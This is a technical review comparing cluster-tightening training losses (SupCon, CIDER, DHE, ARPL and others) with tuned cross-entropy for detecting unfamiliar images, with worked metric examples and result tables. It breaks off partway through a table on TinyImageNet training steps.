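# Do cluster-tightening losses detect unfamiliar inputs better than well-tuned cross-entropy training?

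## What is being compared, and how detection is measured

An image classifier, today usually a neural network, is trained on labelled examples to assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. In use it also receives pictures of things not on the list, and unless it is designed to handle them, it assigns them to one of the known classes anyway. Two research fields, open-set recognition and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, study how to make a classifier flag such pictures. One approach is to change the training loss, the number that training minimizes, so that the network's internal representations of each class form a tight cluster. Researchers who propose these cluster-tightening losses have reported large gains over standard training with the cross-entropy loss. Researchers dispute how much of the gain comes from the loss, because the networks in these comparisons often differed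 in other ways too.

Hassen and Chan (2018), in *Learning a Neural-network-based Representation for Open Set Recognition*, illustrate the problem with a classifier that does well at sorting pictures of cats and dogs. If it is given a picture of a fox, it labels the fox a cat or a dog because those are its only two outputs.

A network's confidence, taken at face value, is a poor guide to whether an input such as the fox is unfamiliar. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and the average probability of the predicted digit was 91%. They also found that unfamiliar inputs tend to get lower probabilities than correctly classified familiar ones. A detector needs only this ordering and a threshold, so it can use the probabilities even when their values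 are misleading.

### Two tasks, and two grades of difficulty

In open-set recognition, as Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) formalise it in *Open-Set Recognition*, a model is trained on a set of known classes and tested on images from both those classes and classes absent from training. For each image, the model returns a probability for every known class and a separate score for whether the image belongs to any of them. Researchers usually build the test by splitting one dataset. The standard test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, uses six classes for training and keeps four as unknowns. TinyImageNet is split into 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones, and the benchmark suite *OpenOOD* (2022) includes an even split of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. Results depend on which classes are chosen as known, so researchers commonly average over five splits.

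OOD detection tests normally keep the training dataset whole and take the unfamiliar images from other datasets. A network trained on all of CIFAR-10 might be tested on photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset), close-ups of textures, or landscapes and interiors. In their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) treat open-set recognition and OOD detection as the same problem, detecting new categories, with different benchmark conventions. They note that open-set recognition discourages extra training data, whereas some OOD methods train on sample outliers. The extra data gives those methods an advantage unrelated to tight clusters.

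The choice of benchmark affects what a good result means. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, separate semantic shift, where the category is new, from covariate shift, where the look of the images changes. An image of a house number differs from a CIFAR-10 photograph in both respects, so a detector may detect it from its colours and edges alone. However, when Wang and colleagues tested methods from each field on the other's benchmarks, the two sets of results were strongly correlated.

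Near-OOD images resemble the training classes and far-OOD images do not. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the benchmark suite, puts CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet in the near group because they also show specific objects. The far group contains digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. ImageNet's thousand classes were too varied to separate near from far by meaning, so the paper groups the test datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. "Near" on ImageNet therefore means "hard for existing detectors", which is slightly different from resembling the training classes.

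### From image to detection score

A classifying network works in two stages. The first turns an image $x$ into a vector of features, $\phi(x)$. The second, a linear layer with weights $W$, turns the features into one number per known class. These numbers are the logits; in the notation of *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition* (2021), $f(x) = W^\top \phi(x)$. The softmax function then converts the $K$ logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

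$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

For a training image with correct class $y$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}} = -\log p_y(x).$$

If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and at 0.95 it is about 0.05. Training adjusts both stages to lower the average loss.

Once training has ended, anyone can compute a detection score from the network without changing it. Researchers call such scores post-hoc methods. The oldest baseline is the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

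$$S_{\mathrm{MSP}}(x) = \max_i p_i(x)$$

Vaze and colleagues proposed the maximum logit score (MLS) in its place:

$$S_{\mathrm{MLS}}(x) = \max_i f_i(x)$$

MSP and MLS can rank images differently, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. Suppose a dog photograph produces logits of 5 for cat and 8 for dog, and the fox produces 2 and 5. The gap is 3 in both cases, so MSP is 0.95 for both and cannot separate them. MLS is 8 for the dog and 5 for the fox. These numbers are invented, but unfamiliar images do tend to produce shorter feature vectors, and the softmax removes much of the information about length.

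The nearest-neighbour (kNN) score skips the logits and works on the features. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, first scale every feature vector to length one, $z = \phi(x)/\lVert \phi(x) \rVert_2$, which places it on a sphere where only its direction matters (a hyperspherical feature). They then measure the distance from the test image's vector $z$ to all the training vectors and take the $k$-th smallest:

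$$S_{k\mathrm{NN}}(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

Here $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest training vector, and the minus sign makes a higher score mean "more familiar", as with the other two scores. In the experiments, $k$ was 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. Unlike MLS, this score ignores the length of the feature vector.

### AUROC and FPR95

To use any score, a user must pick a threshold and reject every image that scores below it. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) evaluates the score without requiring a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one.

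For example, a detector might give three familiar images scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and three unfamiliar ones 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3. There are nine familiar–unfamiliar pairs, and a pair is in the right order if the familiar image scores higher. The images at 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all three unfamiliar ones, so six pairs are in the right order. The image at 0.6 scores higher than those at 0.4 and 0.3 but lower than the one at 0.7, which adds two more. AUROC is the share of pairs in the right order, here eight of nine, or 89%. Random scores would give 50% on average, and a perfect detector would give 100%.

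FPR95 uses a single threshold. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) defines it as the share of unfamiliar images that pass as familiar when the threshold lets 95% of familiar images through. With 10,000 familiar test images, one lowers the threshold until 9,500 pass and then counts the unfamiliar images that also pass. In the toy example, accepting at least 95% of the familiar images means accepting all three, so the threshold drops to 0.6. One of the three unfamiliar images, the one at 0.7, then passes, so FPR95 is 33%.

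FPR95 depends heavily on the familiar images that score as least familiar, and it can change a lot when AUROC changes only a little. Sun and colleagues scored the same cross-entropy network, trained on CIFAR-10, with MSP and with kNN. Switching from MSP to kNN raised average AUROC over five unfamiliar datasets from 90.9% to 94.6%. It cut FPR95 roughly in half, from 57.7% to 29.2%, so the same improvement looks larger when reported as FPR95.

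FPR95 also depends on which class is treated as positive. Zhang and colleagues treat unfamiliar images as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Liang and colleagues define FPR95 differently, so the two measures should not be listed in the same column. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that AUROC stays the same whichever class is labeled positive.

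### Why tight clusters might help, and why they might not

Cross-entropy depends on the features only through the logits. It falls whenever the correct logit rises relative to the others, so a dog picture can lie almost anywhere on the dog side of the boundary and still have a low loss. The linear layer also divides the whole feature space among the known classes, including regions that contain no training images. *Class-Specific Semantic Reconstruction for Open Set Recognition* (2022) gives this partition as the reason many researchers turned to compact representations.

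Hassen and Chan wanted examples of one class to lie close together and different classes to lie far apart. This, they argued, leaves larger empty spaces between the known classes, and an unknown input that falls into one of them is easier to notice. Their loss expresses the idea almost word for word:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert z_i - \mu_{y_i} \rVert_2^2 \;-\; \min_{m \neq n} \lVert \mu_m - \mu_n \rVert_2^2$$

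In this formula, $z_i$ is the network's output vector for training example $i$, not scaled to length one, and $\mu_{y_i}$ is the mean vector of its class. The first term shrinks the clusters, and the second pushes the two closest class means apart. The detection score is the distance to the nearest class mean. On handwritten digits with six known and four unknown classes, AUROC averaged 95.9% over 30 runs, compared with 92.8% for cross-entropy.

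Other losses form the clusters differently. *Class Anchor Clustering* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2020) pulls each class towards a fixed centre in logit space, because earlier distance-based detectors had assumed a clustering that cross-entropy does not guarantee. SupCon and CIDER work with unit-length vectors, pulling those of the same class together and pushing different classes apart. These losses differ from cross-entropy partly in degree, since long cross-entropy training can also shrink each class towards a single point (neural collapse).

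The argument's weakness is that training computes all of these losses on known classes only, so no term penalises a network for placing the fox in the middle of the dog cluster. This could well happen, because a network that maps every dog to nearly the same point, whatever its coat, ears or muzzle, has learned to ignore the kind of difference that would distinguish a fox from a dog.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that distance-based methods assume unfamiliar inputs lie relatively far from the familiar data. Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), who introduced CIDER in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, assume more specifically that such inputs fall between the clusters, with a fox, for example, between cat and dog. They found that after SupCon training on CIFAR-10, the average angle between familiar and unfamiliar images was only 29.86 degrees, which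 they judged too small for good separation. CIDER pushes the classes further apart, which may well work, but its loss also covers only known classes, so geometry alone does not show whether unfamiliar images end up in the wider gaps.

### What a controlled comparison holds fixed

An experiment that would settle the question changes only the loss and keeps the network, training recipe, tuning effort, detection score and test images the same. Published comparisons often don't do this. Vaze and colleagues observe that new open-set methods typically come with their own learning-rate schedules, network designs or augmentations (random alterations of the training images), and that papers introducing these methods often omit closed-set accuracy (accuracy on the known classes). Readers then can't tell whether a new loss improves the detection of unknowns specifically or the classifier as a whole.

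The detection score is easy to overlook. Wang and colleagues sort methods into scoring rules, which work on a finished network, and specialised training, which changes how the network learns. Many proposals combine the two. Changing the score can halve FPR95 on an unchanged network, so comparing a new loss scored with kNN to cross-entropy scored with MSP gives only weak evidence about the loss.

Using one fixed score can skew the comparison, because every score favors some losses over others. Sun and colleagues found that kNN works best on compact, unit-length features, which the hyperspherical losses produce, while MLS uses the feature length that those losses discard. It is safer to report each loss under several scores.

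The training recipe raises a similar difficulty. Sun and colleagues trained their SupCon network for 500 epochs (passes through the training data), following that loss's original settings, but trained their cross-entropy network for only 100. Comparing the two networks therefore doesn't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of longer training. But using identical settings for every method can be unfair to methods developed under different ones. When Vaze and colleagues retrained OpenHybrid, a method that fits a density model to the classifier's features, under their own recipe, it fell well short of its published results. They attributed this to its original training, which ran for 10,000 epochs with batches of 1,024 images, whereas their own models were trained for 600 epochs with batches of 128.

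The comparison is fairer when each loss gets the same tuning budget. The images used for tuning also matter. Liang and colleagues tuned their detector, ODIN, on 1,000 images held out from each unfamiliar dataset they then tested it on, so its settings already suited that kind of image. Zhang and colleagues tuned on separate validation images whose unfamiliar categories do not appear in the test set.

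## The reported gains from contrastive and hyperspherical training

Some of the best evidence for cluster-tightening losses comes from Sun and colleagues, because they applied the same kNN score to a network trained with cross-entropy and one trained with supervised contrastive learning (SupCon). Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues had designed SupCon for ordinary classification in *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020). Their ResNet-200 reached 81.4% accuracy on ImageNet, 0.8 percentage points above the best earlier figure for that architecture. Detection researchers then adopted the loss unchanged.

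### How SupCon shapes the features

SupCon compares training images with one another. For each image in a batch, the method makes two randomly altered copies, called views. The network turns every view into features, and a small extra network, the projection head, maps these to a shorter vector $z$ of length one. Write $A(i)$ for all the other views in the batch and $P(i)$ for those among them that share the class of view $i$. The loss is

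$$L_{\mathrm{SupCon}} = \sum_{i} \frac{-1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p / \tau)}{\sum_{a \in A(i)} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a / \tau)}$$

For vectors of length one, the product $z_i \cdot z_p$ is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The temperature $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in angle. The fraction is a softmax over the other views instead of over classes. In a batch of 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, the loss pulls each dog view towards about 200 other dog views and pushes it away from about 1,840 views of other classes.

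After training, Khosla and colleagues discard the projection head and use cross-entropy to fit a linear classifier to the frozen features. Cross-entropy therefore affects the class predictions but not the features that a kNN detector uses.

### The nearest-neighbour comparison

Sun and colleagues tested the cross-entropy and SupCon networks for CIFAR-10 against five sets of unfamiliar images, using kNN to score both. SupCon cut average FPR95 from 29.15% to 11.07% and raised AUROC from 94.55% to 97.93%. FPR95 fell on all five sets, most on house numbers (from 27.97% to 2.42%) and least on iSUN, a collection of scenes (from 24.68% to 20.06%).

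FPR95 is 46.6 points lower for SupCon with kNN than for the older baseline, cross-entropy with MSP. Switching the score from MSP to kNN on the cross-entropy network accounts for 28.5 of those points, more than half, and switching the training to SupCon accounts for the other 18.1. In AUROC the two steps add similar amounts, 3.7 and 3.4 points. This is only one way to divide the gain, and the paper has no MSP result for the SupCon network that would allow the steps to be compared in the opposite order.

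The result held on ImageNet with a larger network. Under kNN, SupCon training lowered average FPR95 from 54.68% to 38.47% and raised AUROC from 84.37% to 90.91%. Three of the four unfamiliar sets became easier to detect, but textures became slightly harder, with FPR95 rising from 10.90% to 15.55%. The SupCon network also classified more accurately (79.10% against 75.08%), so the gain may come partly from better features in general.

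Sun and colleagues emphasise larger differences, but these do not isolate the effect of the training loss. Their abstract gives a reduction of 24.77 points on ImageNet, which comes from comparing kNN with the Mahalanobis score on the same SupCon network, so it concerns only the score. (The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class centre, allowing for how widely the training features vary in each direction.) Another figure, 18.01 points, is the difference between SupCon using kNN and cross-entropy using ODIN, so both the loss and the score change. When only the loss changes, the difference is 16.21 points.

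The choice of score can also cancel the benefit of the loss. On ImageNet, SupCon features with the Mahalanobis score gave an FPR95 of 63.24%, worse than cross-entropy features with kNN. A detail of the score can matter more than the loss. When Sun and colleagues did not scale features to length one, FPR95 on the SupCon network rose by 61.05 points.

They also tested the CIFAR-10 network on CIFAR-100 images, which are harder to detect as unfamiliar. SupCon with kNN had an FPR95 of 38.83%, more than three times its average on the five standard sets. The test didn't include a cross-entropy network, so it doesn't show whether the loss helps with near-OOD images.

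### How CIDER spreads the classes out

CIDER, which Ming and colleagues designed to push the classes further apart than SupCon does, gives each class $c$ a prototype $\mu_c$, a vector of length one that marks the centre of the class on the sphere. The compactness loss pulls images towards the prototype of their own class:

$$L_{\mathrm{comp}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot \mu_{y_i} / \tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} \exp(z_i \cdot \mu_j / \tau)}$$

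The dispersion loss pushes the $C$ prototypes away from each other:

$$L_{\mathrm{dis}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} \log \left( \frac{1}{C-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \exp(\mu_i \cdot \mu_j / \tau) \right)$$

Training minimises $L_{\mathrm{dis}} + \lambda_c L_{\mathrm{comp}}$, with $\lambda_c = 2$ and $\tau = 0.1$ in the main experiments. The compactness loss has the same form as cross-entropy, with $z_i \cdot \mu_j / \tau$ in place of the logits. CIDER adds the unit sphere, prototypes computed as averages, and the dispersion term.

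A training step starts with a batch of 512 images and two views of each. The network and its projection head turn every view into 128 numbers, which the method scales to length one. Each view then shifts the prototype of its class a little:

$$\mu_c \leftarrow \mathrm{Normalize}\big(\alpha \mu_c + (1-\alpha) z\big), \qquad \alpha = 0.95$$

Suppose, in an invented two-dimensional example, that the cat prototype is $(1, 0)$, the dog prototype is $(0, 1)$, and a cat picture has the features $(0.8, 0.6)$. The update turns the cat prototype by less than two degrees, to about $(0.9995, 0.030)$. The picture then has a cosine of 0.818 with cat and 0.6 with dog. Dividing these cosines by $\tau = 0.1$ and applying the softmax gives a cat probability of 0.90 and a compactness loss of 0.107. With only two classes, the dispersion loss is the cosine between the prototypes divided by $\tau$, here 0.303.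 The total loss is $0.303 + 2 \times 0.107$, or about 0.52. The step ends by adjusting the network to lower this total.

Training does not adjust the prototypes directly but updates them as averages of features, so the dispersion term can affect the network only through the current features' small share of each average. When Ming and colleagues had training adjust the prototypes directly, average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was about five points worse.

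### What CIDER gained, and over what

For CIFAR-100, Ming and colleagues report that CIDER had an average FPR95 of 40.85% and an AUROC of 89.34% with the kNN score, compared with 60.22% and 86.14% for SupCon. The 19.37-point gap in FPR95 is the paper's main claim. The comparison isolates the effect of the loss fairly well, because both methods used the same network, training length and score. With the Mahalanobis score, CIDER's FPR95 was also lower than SupCon's, by 22.51 points.

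Neither comparison involves cross-entropy. The table below lists the results from both papers in which at least two kinds of training use the same score. It also includes the cross-entropy results that readers are most likely to compare them with.

| Source and training data | Score | Cross-entropy | SupCon | CIDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | MSP | 57.67 / 90.86 | not reported | – |
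| | Mahalanobis | 37.94 / 86.50 | 16.52 / 97.15 | – |
| | kNN | 29.15 / 94.55 | 11.07 / 97.93 | – |
| Sun and colleagues, ImageNet | Mahalanobis | 87.43 / 55.47 | 63.24 / 80.09 | – |
| | kNN | 54.68 / 84.37 | 38.47 / 90.91 | – |
| Ming and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | Energy | 70.72 / 82.55 | not reported | not reported |
| | Mahalanobis | 80.15 / 79.53 | 67.16 / 85.90 | 44.65 / not reported |
| | kNN | not reported | 60.22 / 86.14 | 40.85 / 89.34 |

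*Average FPR95 / AUROC in per cent. The energy score combines all the logits into one number.*

The table has no result for cross-entropy with kNN on CIFAR-100. Sun and colleagues don't report one either, because their CIFAR-100 results, which come from a different network, include kNN only with SupCon. When both methods use the Mahalanobis score, CIDER's FPR95 is 35.5 points below that of cross-entropy. But the cross-entropy network does almost ten points worse with Mahalanobis than with energy, so this comparison probably overstates CIDER's advantage. Zhang and colleagues later tested CIDER and cross-entropy training under a shared protocol.

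Most of CIDER's gain over SupCon comes from four of the five unfamiliar sets. On house numbers, for instance, FPR95 fell from 39.23% to 12.55%. On Places365, a set of scene photographs, FPR95 barely changed (80.74% to 79.93%), and AUROC dropped from 77.58% to 74.87%, below the 76.37% that cross-entropy with the energy score reached on the same images. CIDER did improve on iSUN, another set of scenes, cutting FPR95 from 74.99% to 45.97%.

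Spreading the classes apart seems to have mattered more than tightening them. When Ming and colleagues trained with the compactness loss alone, average AUROC was 85.67%, slightly below SupCon. Adding the dispersion loss raised it to 89.34%, although AUROC on Places365 fell from 79.63% to 74.87%. Measurements on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this: the average angle between an image and its class centre shrank only from 24.5 degrees with cross-entropy to 21.4 with CIDER, while the angle between class centres grew from 67.2 to 87.5.

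The gain is also reported more precisely than the evidence supports. Over three training runs with different random seeds, CIDER's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 averaged 44.43%, with a standard deviation of 3.68, and its AUROC averaged 88.16%. The main result of 40.85% is therefore from one of the better runs. Using the average instead would reduce CIDER's advantage over SupCon to 15.8 points, and the paper reports no repeated runs for SupCon. In an earlier version of the paper, Ming and colleagues reported a gain of 13.33 points over their closest rival.

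On CIFAR-10, CIDER had little room to improve on SupCon. Its FPR95 was 12.95%, compared with 14.56% for SupCon with the Mahalanobis score, which CIDER also used on this dataset according to the appendix. SupCon's AUROC was slightly higher, at 97.38% against 97.26%. Sun and colleagues had already reported an FPR95 of 11.07% for SupCon with kNN, lower than either.

For a larger test, Ming and colleagues fine-tuned the last block of an ImageNet-pretrained network for ten epochs on ImageNet-100, a subset of 100 classes. CIDER beat SupCon on all four unfamiliar sets, with kNN as the score for both. They plotted these results but did not tabulate them. They also included no network fine-tuned with cross-entropy, so no ImageNet result compares CIDER with standard training.

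### The training behind each number

Even when the score is held fixed, differences in the training recipe can affect the comparison. In both papers the cross-entropy and contrastive networks share an architecture, an optimiser (stochastic gradient descent with momentum 0.9) and a weight decay of $10^{-4}$, but much of the rest differs or is not reported.

| Source and training | Network | Epochs | Batch size | Starting learning rate | Augmentation | Projection head |
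|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, cross-entropy, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 100 | not stated | 0.1, cut in steps | not stated | none described |
| Sun and colleagues, SupCon, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 500 | 1,024 | 0.5, cosine decay | two views per image; kinds not stated | 128 outputs |
| Sun and colleagues, cross-entropy, ImageNet | ResNet-50 | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | none described |
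| Sun and colleagues, SupCon, ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 700 | 1,024 | 0.5, cosine decay | two views per image; kinds not stated | 128 outputs |
| Ming and colleagues, cross-entropy | ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10), ResNet-34 (CIFAR-100) | 100 (CIFAR-10), 200 (CIFAR-100) | not stated | 0.1, cut in steps | not stated | none described |
| Ming and colleagues, SupCon and CIDER | ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10), ResNet-34 (CIFAR-100) | 500 | 512 | 0.5, cosine decay | two views per image; kinds not stated | two layers, 128 outputs |

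The gap in training is larger than the epoch counts suggest, because a contrastive epoch uses each image twice. Its 500 epochs therefore amount to 1,000 views of each image. If cross-entropy training used one view per epoch, as is usual, it had 100 views of each image on CIFAR-10 and 200 on CIFAR-100. The contrastive networks then had ten times as much training on CIFAR-10 and five times as much on CIFAR-100, which could by itself account for some of the difference in results.

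The missing augmentation settings are just as much of a problem, because contrastive methods commonly use stronger image augmentations than standard training. Neither paper names the augmentations used for either kind of network, so a reader can't tell from the text whether the cross-entropy networks had the same ones.

The CIFAR-10 baselines in the two papers are not independent either, because Ming and colleagues used the cross-entropy networks that Sun and colleagues had released. This keeps the figures consistent across papers, but any weakness in those networks affects the baselines in both.

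### Later methods, older baselines

*Provable Discriminative Hyperspherical Embedding for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar claim for DHE, a method that fixes the prototypes before training the network. DHE first spaces the prototypes evenly and as far apart as possible. For $K$ classes, this gives every pair a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$, which is an angle of 96.4 degrees for ten classes and 90.6 degrees for a hundred. DHE then trains the network with a loss of the same form as CIDER's compactness term.

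They support the design with a theorem that the false positive rate of a distance-based score is proportional to the average distance within classes divided by the average distance between them. Neither distance depends on the unfamiliar images, so the theorem can hold only under some assumption about where those images fall.

On CIFAR-100, Zou and colleagues report an FPR95 of 43.52% for DHE and 48.89% for CIDER, a reduction of 5.37 points with kNN as the score for both. AUROC rose much less, from 87.39% to 87.82%. The reduction in FPR95 depends on their own figure for CIDER. Ming and colleagues had published 40.85% for CIDER, which is better than DHE's result, and a three-run average of 44.43%, which is less than a point worse than DHE's. Given how much CIDER varies between runs, DHE's advantage in detection is unproven. Its advantage in speed is clearer, at 50 seconds per epoch compared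 with 131 for CIDER.

DHE's training follows CIDER's main settings, with 500 epochs and batches of 512. Zou and colleagues seem to have rerun the contrastive baselines but copied the cross-entropy results from earlier work. Their average FPR95 values for ODIN, Mahalanobis and energy match those in the CIDER paper to the second decimal, while their values for SupCon and CIDER differ. They don't include a cross-entropy network with kNN.

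*How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same baseline. Its method, PID, gives each class several prototypes and changes the number during training by splitting a prototype whose images are too spread out and deleting one that lies too close to another class. With 500 epochs of training and the Mahalanobis score, PID reached an FPR95 of 25.27% and an AUROC of 93.93% on CIFAR-100. The paper's MSP, ODIN and energy rows repeat the CIDER paper's figures on all five unfamiliar sets. PID is therefore compared with cross-entropy results that are several years old, again without a kNN row.

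PID's result is also sensitive to the threshold in its rule for splitting prototypes. The main experiment sets the threshold to 2.0. The FPR95 was 36.70% at 1.9 and 38.56% at 2.1. The 2.0 setting had the best reported test average, so some of the gain may come from choosing that threshold.

Peng and colleagues include near-OOD tests, where PID has the best averages of the seven methods they compare. Its average AUROC is only slightly higher than that of SupCon with kNN, 80.01% against 79.04%, and the lead depends on a set of resized ImageNet images, on which PID scored 96.00% and SupCon 84.91%. On another set drawn from ImageNet, the two were within half a point of each other. When the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10, which shows object classes absent from CIFAR-100, cross-entropy with MSP had the highest AUROC of the seven methods, at 76.30%, and PID had the lowest, at 67.71%.

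Other recent methods use additional information, which makes the role of the loss harder to isolate. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use DINOv2, a separate pretrained network, to help choose the number of prototypes per class, and they adjust the Mahalanobis score by the quality of each class's prototypes. *Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (2025) arranges the prototypes according to a hierarchy of the classes, in a curved space suited to tree-like structures. It reports better results than CIDER on far-OOD images, and its training loss is a cross-entropy computed from distances to the prototypes.

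## How better-trained classifiers caught up in open-set recognition

For several years, open-set recognition researchers also compared new methods with outdated baselines, using cross-entropy results from 2018. Vaze and colleagues then retrained the cross-entropy classifier with techniques that had become standard in image recognition, and it beat the best published open-set results on four of the six usual benchmarks. Its main rival was ARPL, a method designed specifically to detect unknown classes.

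### ARPL, the purpose-built rival

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition*, built ARPL on an idea from *Learning Open Set Network with Discriminative Reciprocal Points* (2020). Prototype methods such as CIDER give each class a point that stands for its typical features. ARPL gives each class a reciprocal point, which stands for everything outside the class, and trains the network to move the class away from it. For an image with features $\phi(x)$, a vector of $m$ numbers, the distance to the reciprocal point $P_k$ of class $k$ is

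$$d_k(x) = \frac{1}{m}\lVert \phi(x) - P_k \rVert_2^2 - \phi(x) \cdot P_k$$

The first part measures how far apart the two points are, and the second adds distance when they lie in opposite directions from the origin. A softmax over these distances gives the class probabilities, so the network picks the class whose reciprocal point is furthest away. The training loss has two terms:

$$L_{\mathrm{ARPL}} = -\log p_y(x) + \lambda \max\left(\frac{1}{m}\lVert \phi(x) - P_y \rVert_2^2 - R,\; 0\right), \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

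The second term penalises distances beyond a learned margin $R$, which stops a class from moving away without limit. Chen and colleagues wanted the known classes to settle around the edge of a bounded region and unknown images to stay in the middle. The detection score is the largest distance, $\max_k d_k(x)$.

Suppose the reciprocal points are $(-1, 0)$ for cat and $(0, -1)$ for dog. A cat picture with features $(2, 0)$ has a distance of 6.5 from the cat point and 2.5 from the dog point, so its cat probability is 0.98. If $R$ is 1, the margin term adds 0.35 to the loss and pulls the features back slightly. A fox picture with features $(0.2, 0.1)$ has distances of 0.9 and 0.7. Its detection score is the larger of these, 0.9, far below the cat's 6.5.

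ARPL is closer to ordinary training than its description suggests. Expanding the square gives

$$d_k(x) = \frac{\lVert \phi(x) \rVert_2^2}{m} - \left(1 + \frac{2}{m}\right)\phi(x) \cdot P_k + \frac{\lVert P_k \rVert_2^2}{m}$$

The first part is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The rest is linear in the features, so the first loss term is cross-entropy with the last layer written in terms of reciprocal points. ARPL adds the margin term and a detection score equal to a maximum logit plus the squared length of the feature vector divided by $m$.

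A variant, ARPL+CS, also trains on artificial "confusing samples". A generator network makes images that resemble the training data but are equally far from all the reciprocal points, and the classifier learns to treat them as belonging to no particular class.

Neither ARPL nor ARPL+CS explicitly pulls the images of a class towards a shared centre, so they are at most loosely related to the cluster-tightening losses. However, Chen and colleagues also tested GCPL, a prototype method that does pull them together. They used six benchmarks: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet, and CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, which train on four CIFAR-10 classes and take 10 or 50 unknown classes from CIFAR-100. They measured the open-set classification rate (OSCR), which is like AUROC except that a known image counts as a success only if the network also classifies it correctly.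 Averaged over the six benchmarks, GCPL scored 85.9% and cross-entropy 86.0%, so tightening the clusters did not improve the average score. ARPL scored 87.9% and ARPL+CS 89.2%.

ARPL+CS led cross-entropy by 3.2 points on OSCR but by 14 points in the paper's AUROC comparison, where it averaged 93.0% and cross-entropy 79.0%. Chen and colleagues retrained cross-entropy for the OSCR comparison, but their cross-entropy AUROC figures match those published in 2018. Because OSCR and AUROC measure different things, the old baseline may not explain the whole difference between the two leads.

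### Accuracy and detection rise together

Vaze and colleagues found that classifiers with higher accuracy on their known classes also tended to be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, although a very close fit to the known classes might be expected to make them worse at it. They trained models with cross-entropy, ARPL and ARPL+CS on the standard benchmarks, using the settings from the ARPL paper, and compared closed-set accuracy with AUROC. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would mean all points lie on a rising straight line.

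Part of that correlation probably comes from differences between the datasets rather than between the methods. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and unknown digits are easy to detect, while TinyImageNet is hard for both tasks. Plotting the two datasets together would show a positive correlation even if accuracy had no effect on detection within either one.

A larger experiment on ImageNet avoids this problem by keeping the data fixed. Vaze and colleagues took networks of several designs, already trained on the thousand standard ImageNet classes, and tested them on classes from a larger version of the dataset. They chose one thousand "hard" unknown classes, which are close in meaning to the known ones, and one thousand "easy" ones. Across designs, accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.88 on the hard classes and 0.63 on the easy ones. Squaring these figures shows that a linear relationship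 with accuracy accounts for about 77% of the variation in AUROC on the hard classes and 40% on the easy ones. Among the ResNets, one family of designs, the correlations were 0.99 and 1.00.

One network, a vision transformer (ViT), departed from the trend. Vaze and colleagues point out that its pretraining included categories from the "unknown" sets, which gave it an advantage the other designs mostly lacked. They note that the relationship on the small benchmarks looks less clear at very high accuracies. Later studies found settings where the relationship does not hold.

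These correlations do not show that two losses detect unknown images equally well once their accuracies match. The ImageNet networks differ in design and size, and a larger ResNet may do better at both classification and detection regardless of the loss. A loss could also raise AUROC by several points at every level of accuracy without weakening the correlation within each group of networks. Testing for such an effect requires comparing networks that have similar accuracy but different losses.

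### From 57.7% to 83.0% on TinyImageNet

The training recipe mattered most on TinyImageNet. Papers had commonly reported an AUROC of 57.7% for cross-entropy with MSP on this benchmark, not far above chance. *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images* (2018), by Neal, Olson and colleagues, is the source of that figure and also established the suite of six benchmarks. According to Vaze and colleagues, the paper's published code trained every network for only 30 epochs.

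Vaze and colleagues started from the settings in the ARPL paper and improved them one step at a time. The table shows the closed-set accuracy and AUROC after each step, and that step's share of the total 25.3-point gain.

| Change | Accuracy | AUROC | Gain in AUROC | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied baseline, 30 epochs, MSP | – | 57.7 | – | – |
| 100 epochs | 64.3 | 68.9 | 11.2 | 44% |
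| MLS in place of MSP | 64.3 | 69.6 | 0.7 | 3% |
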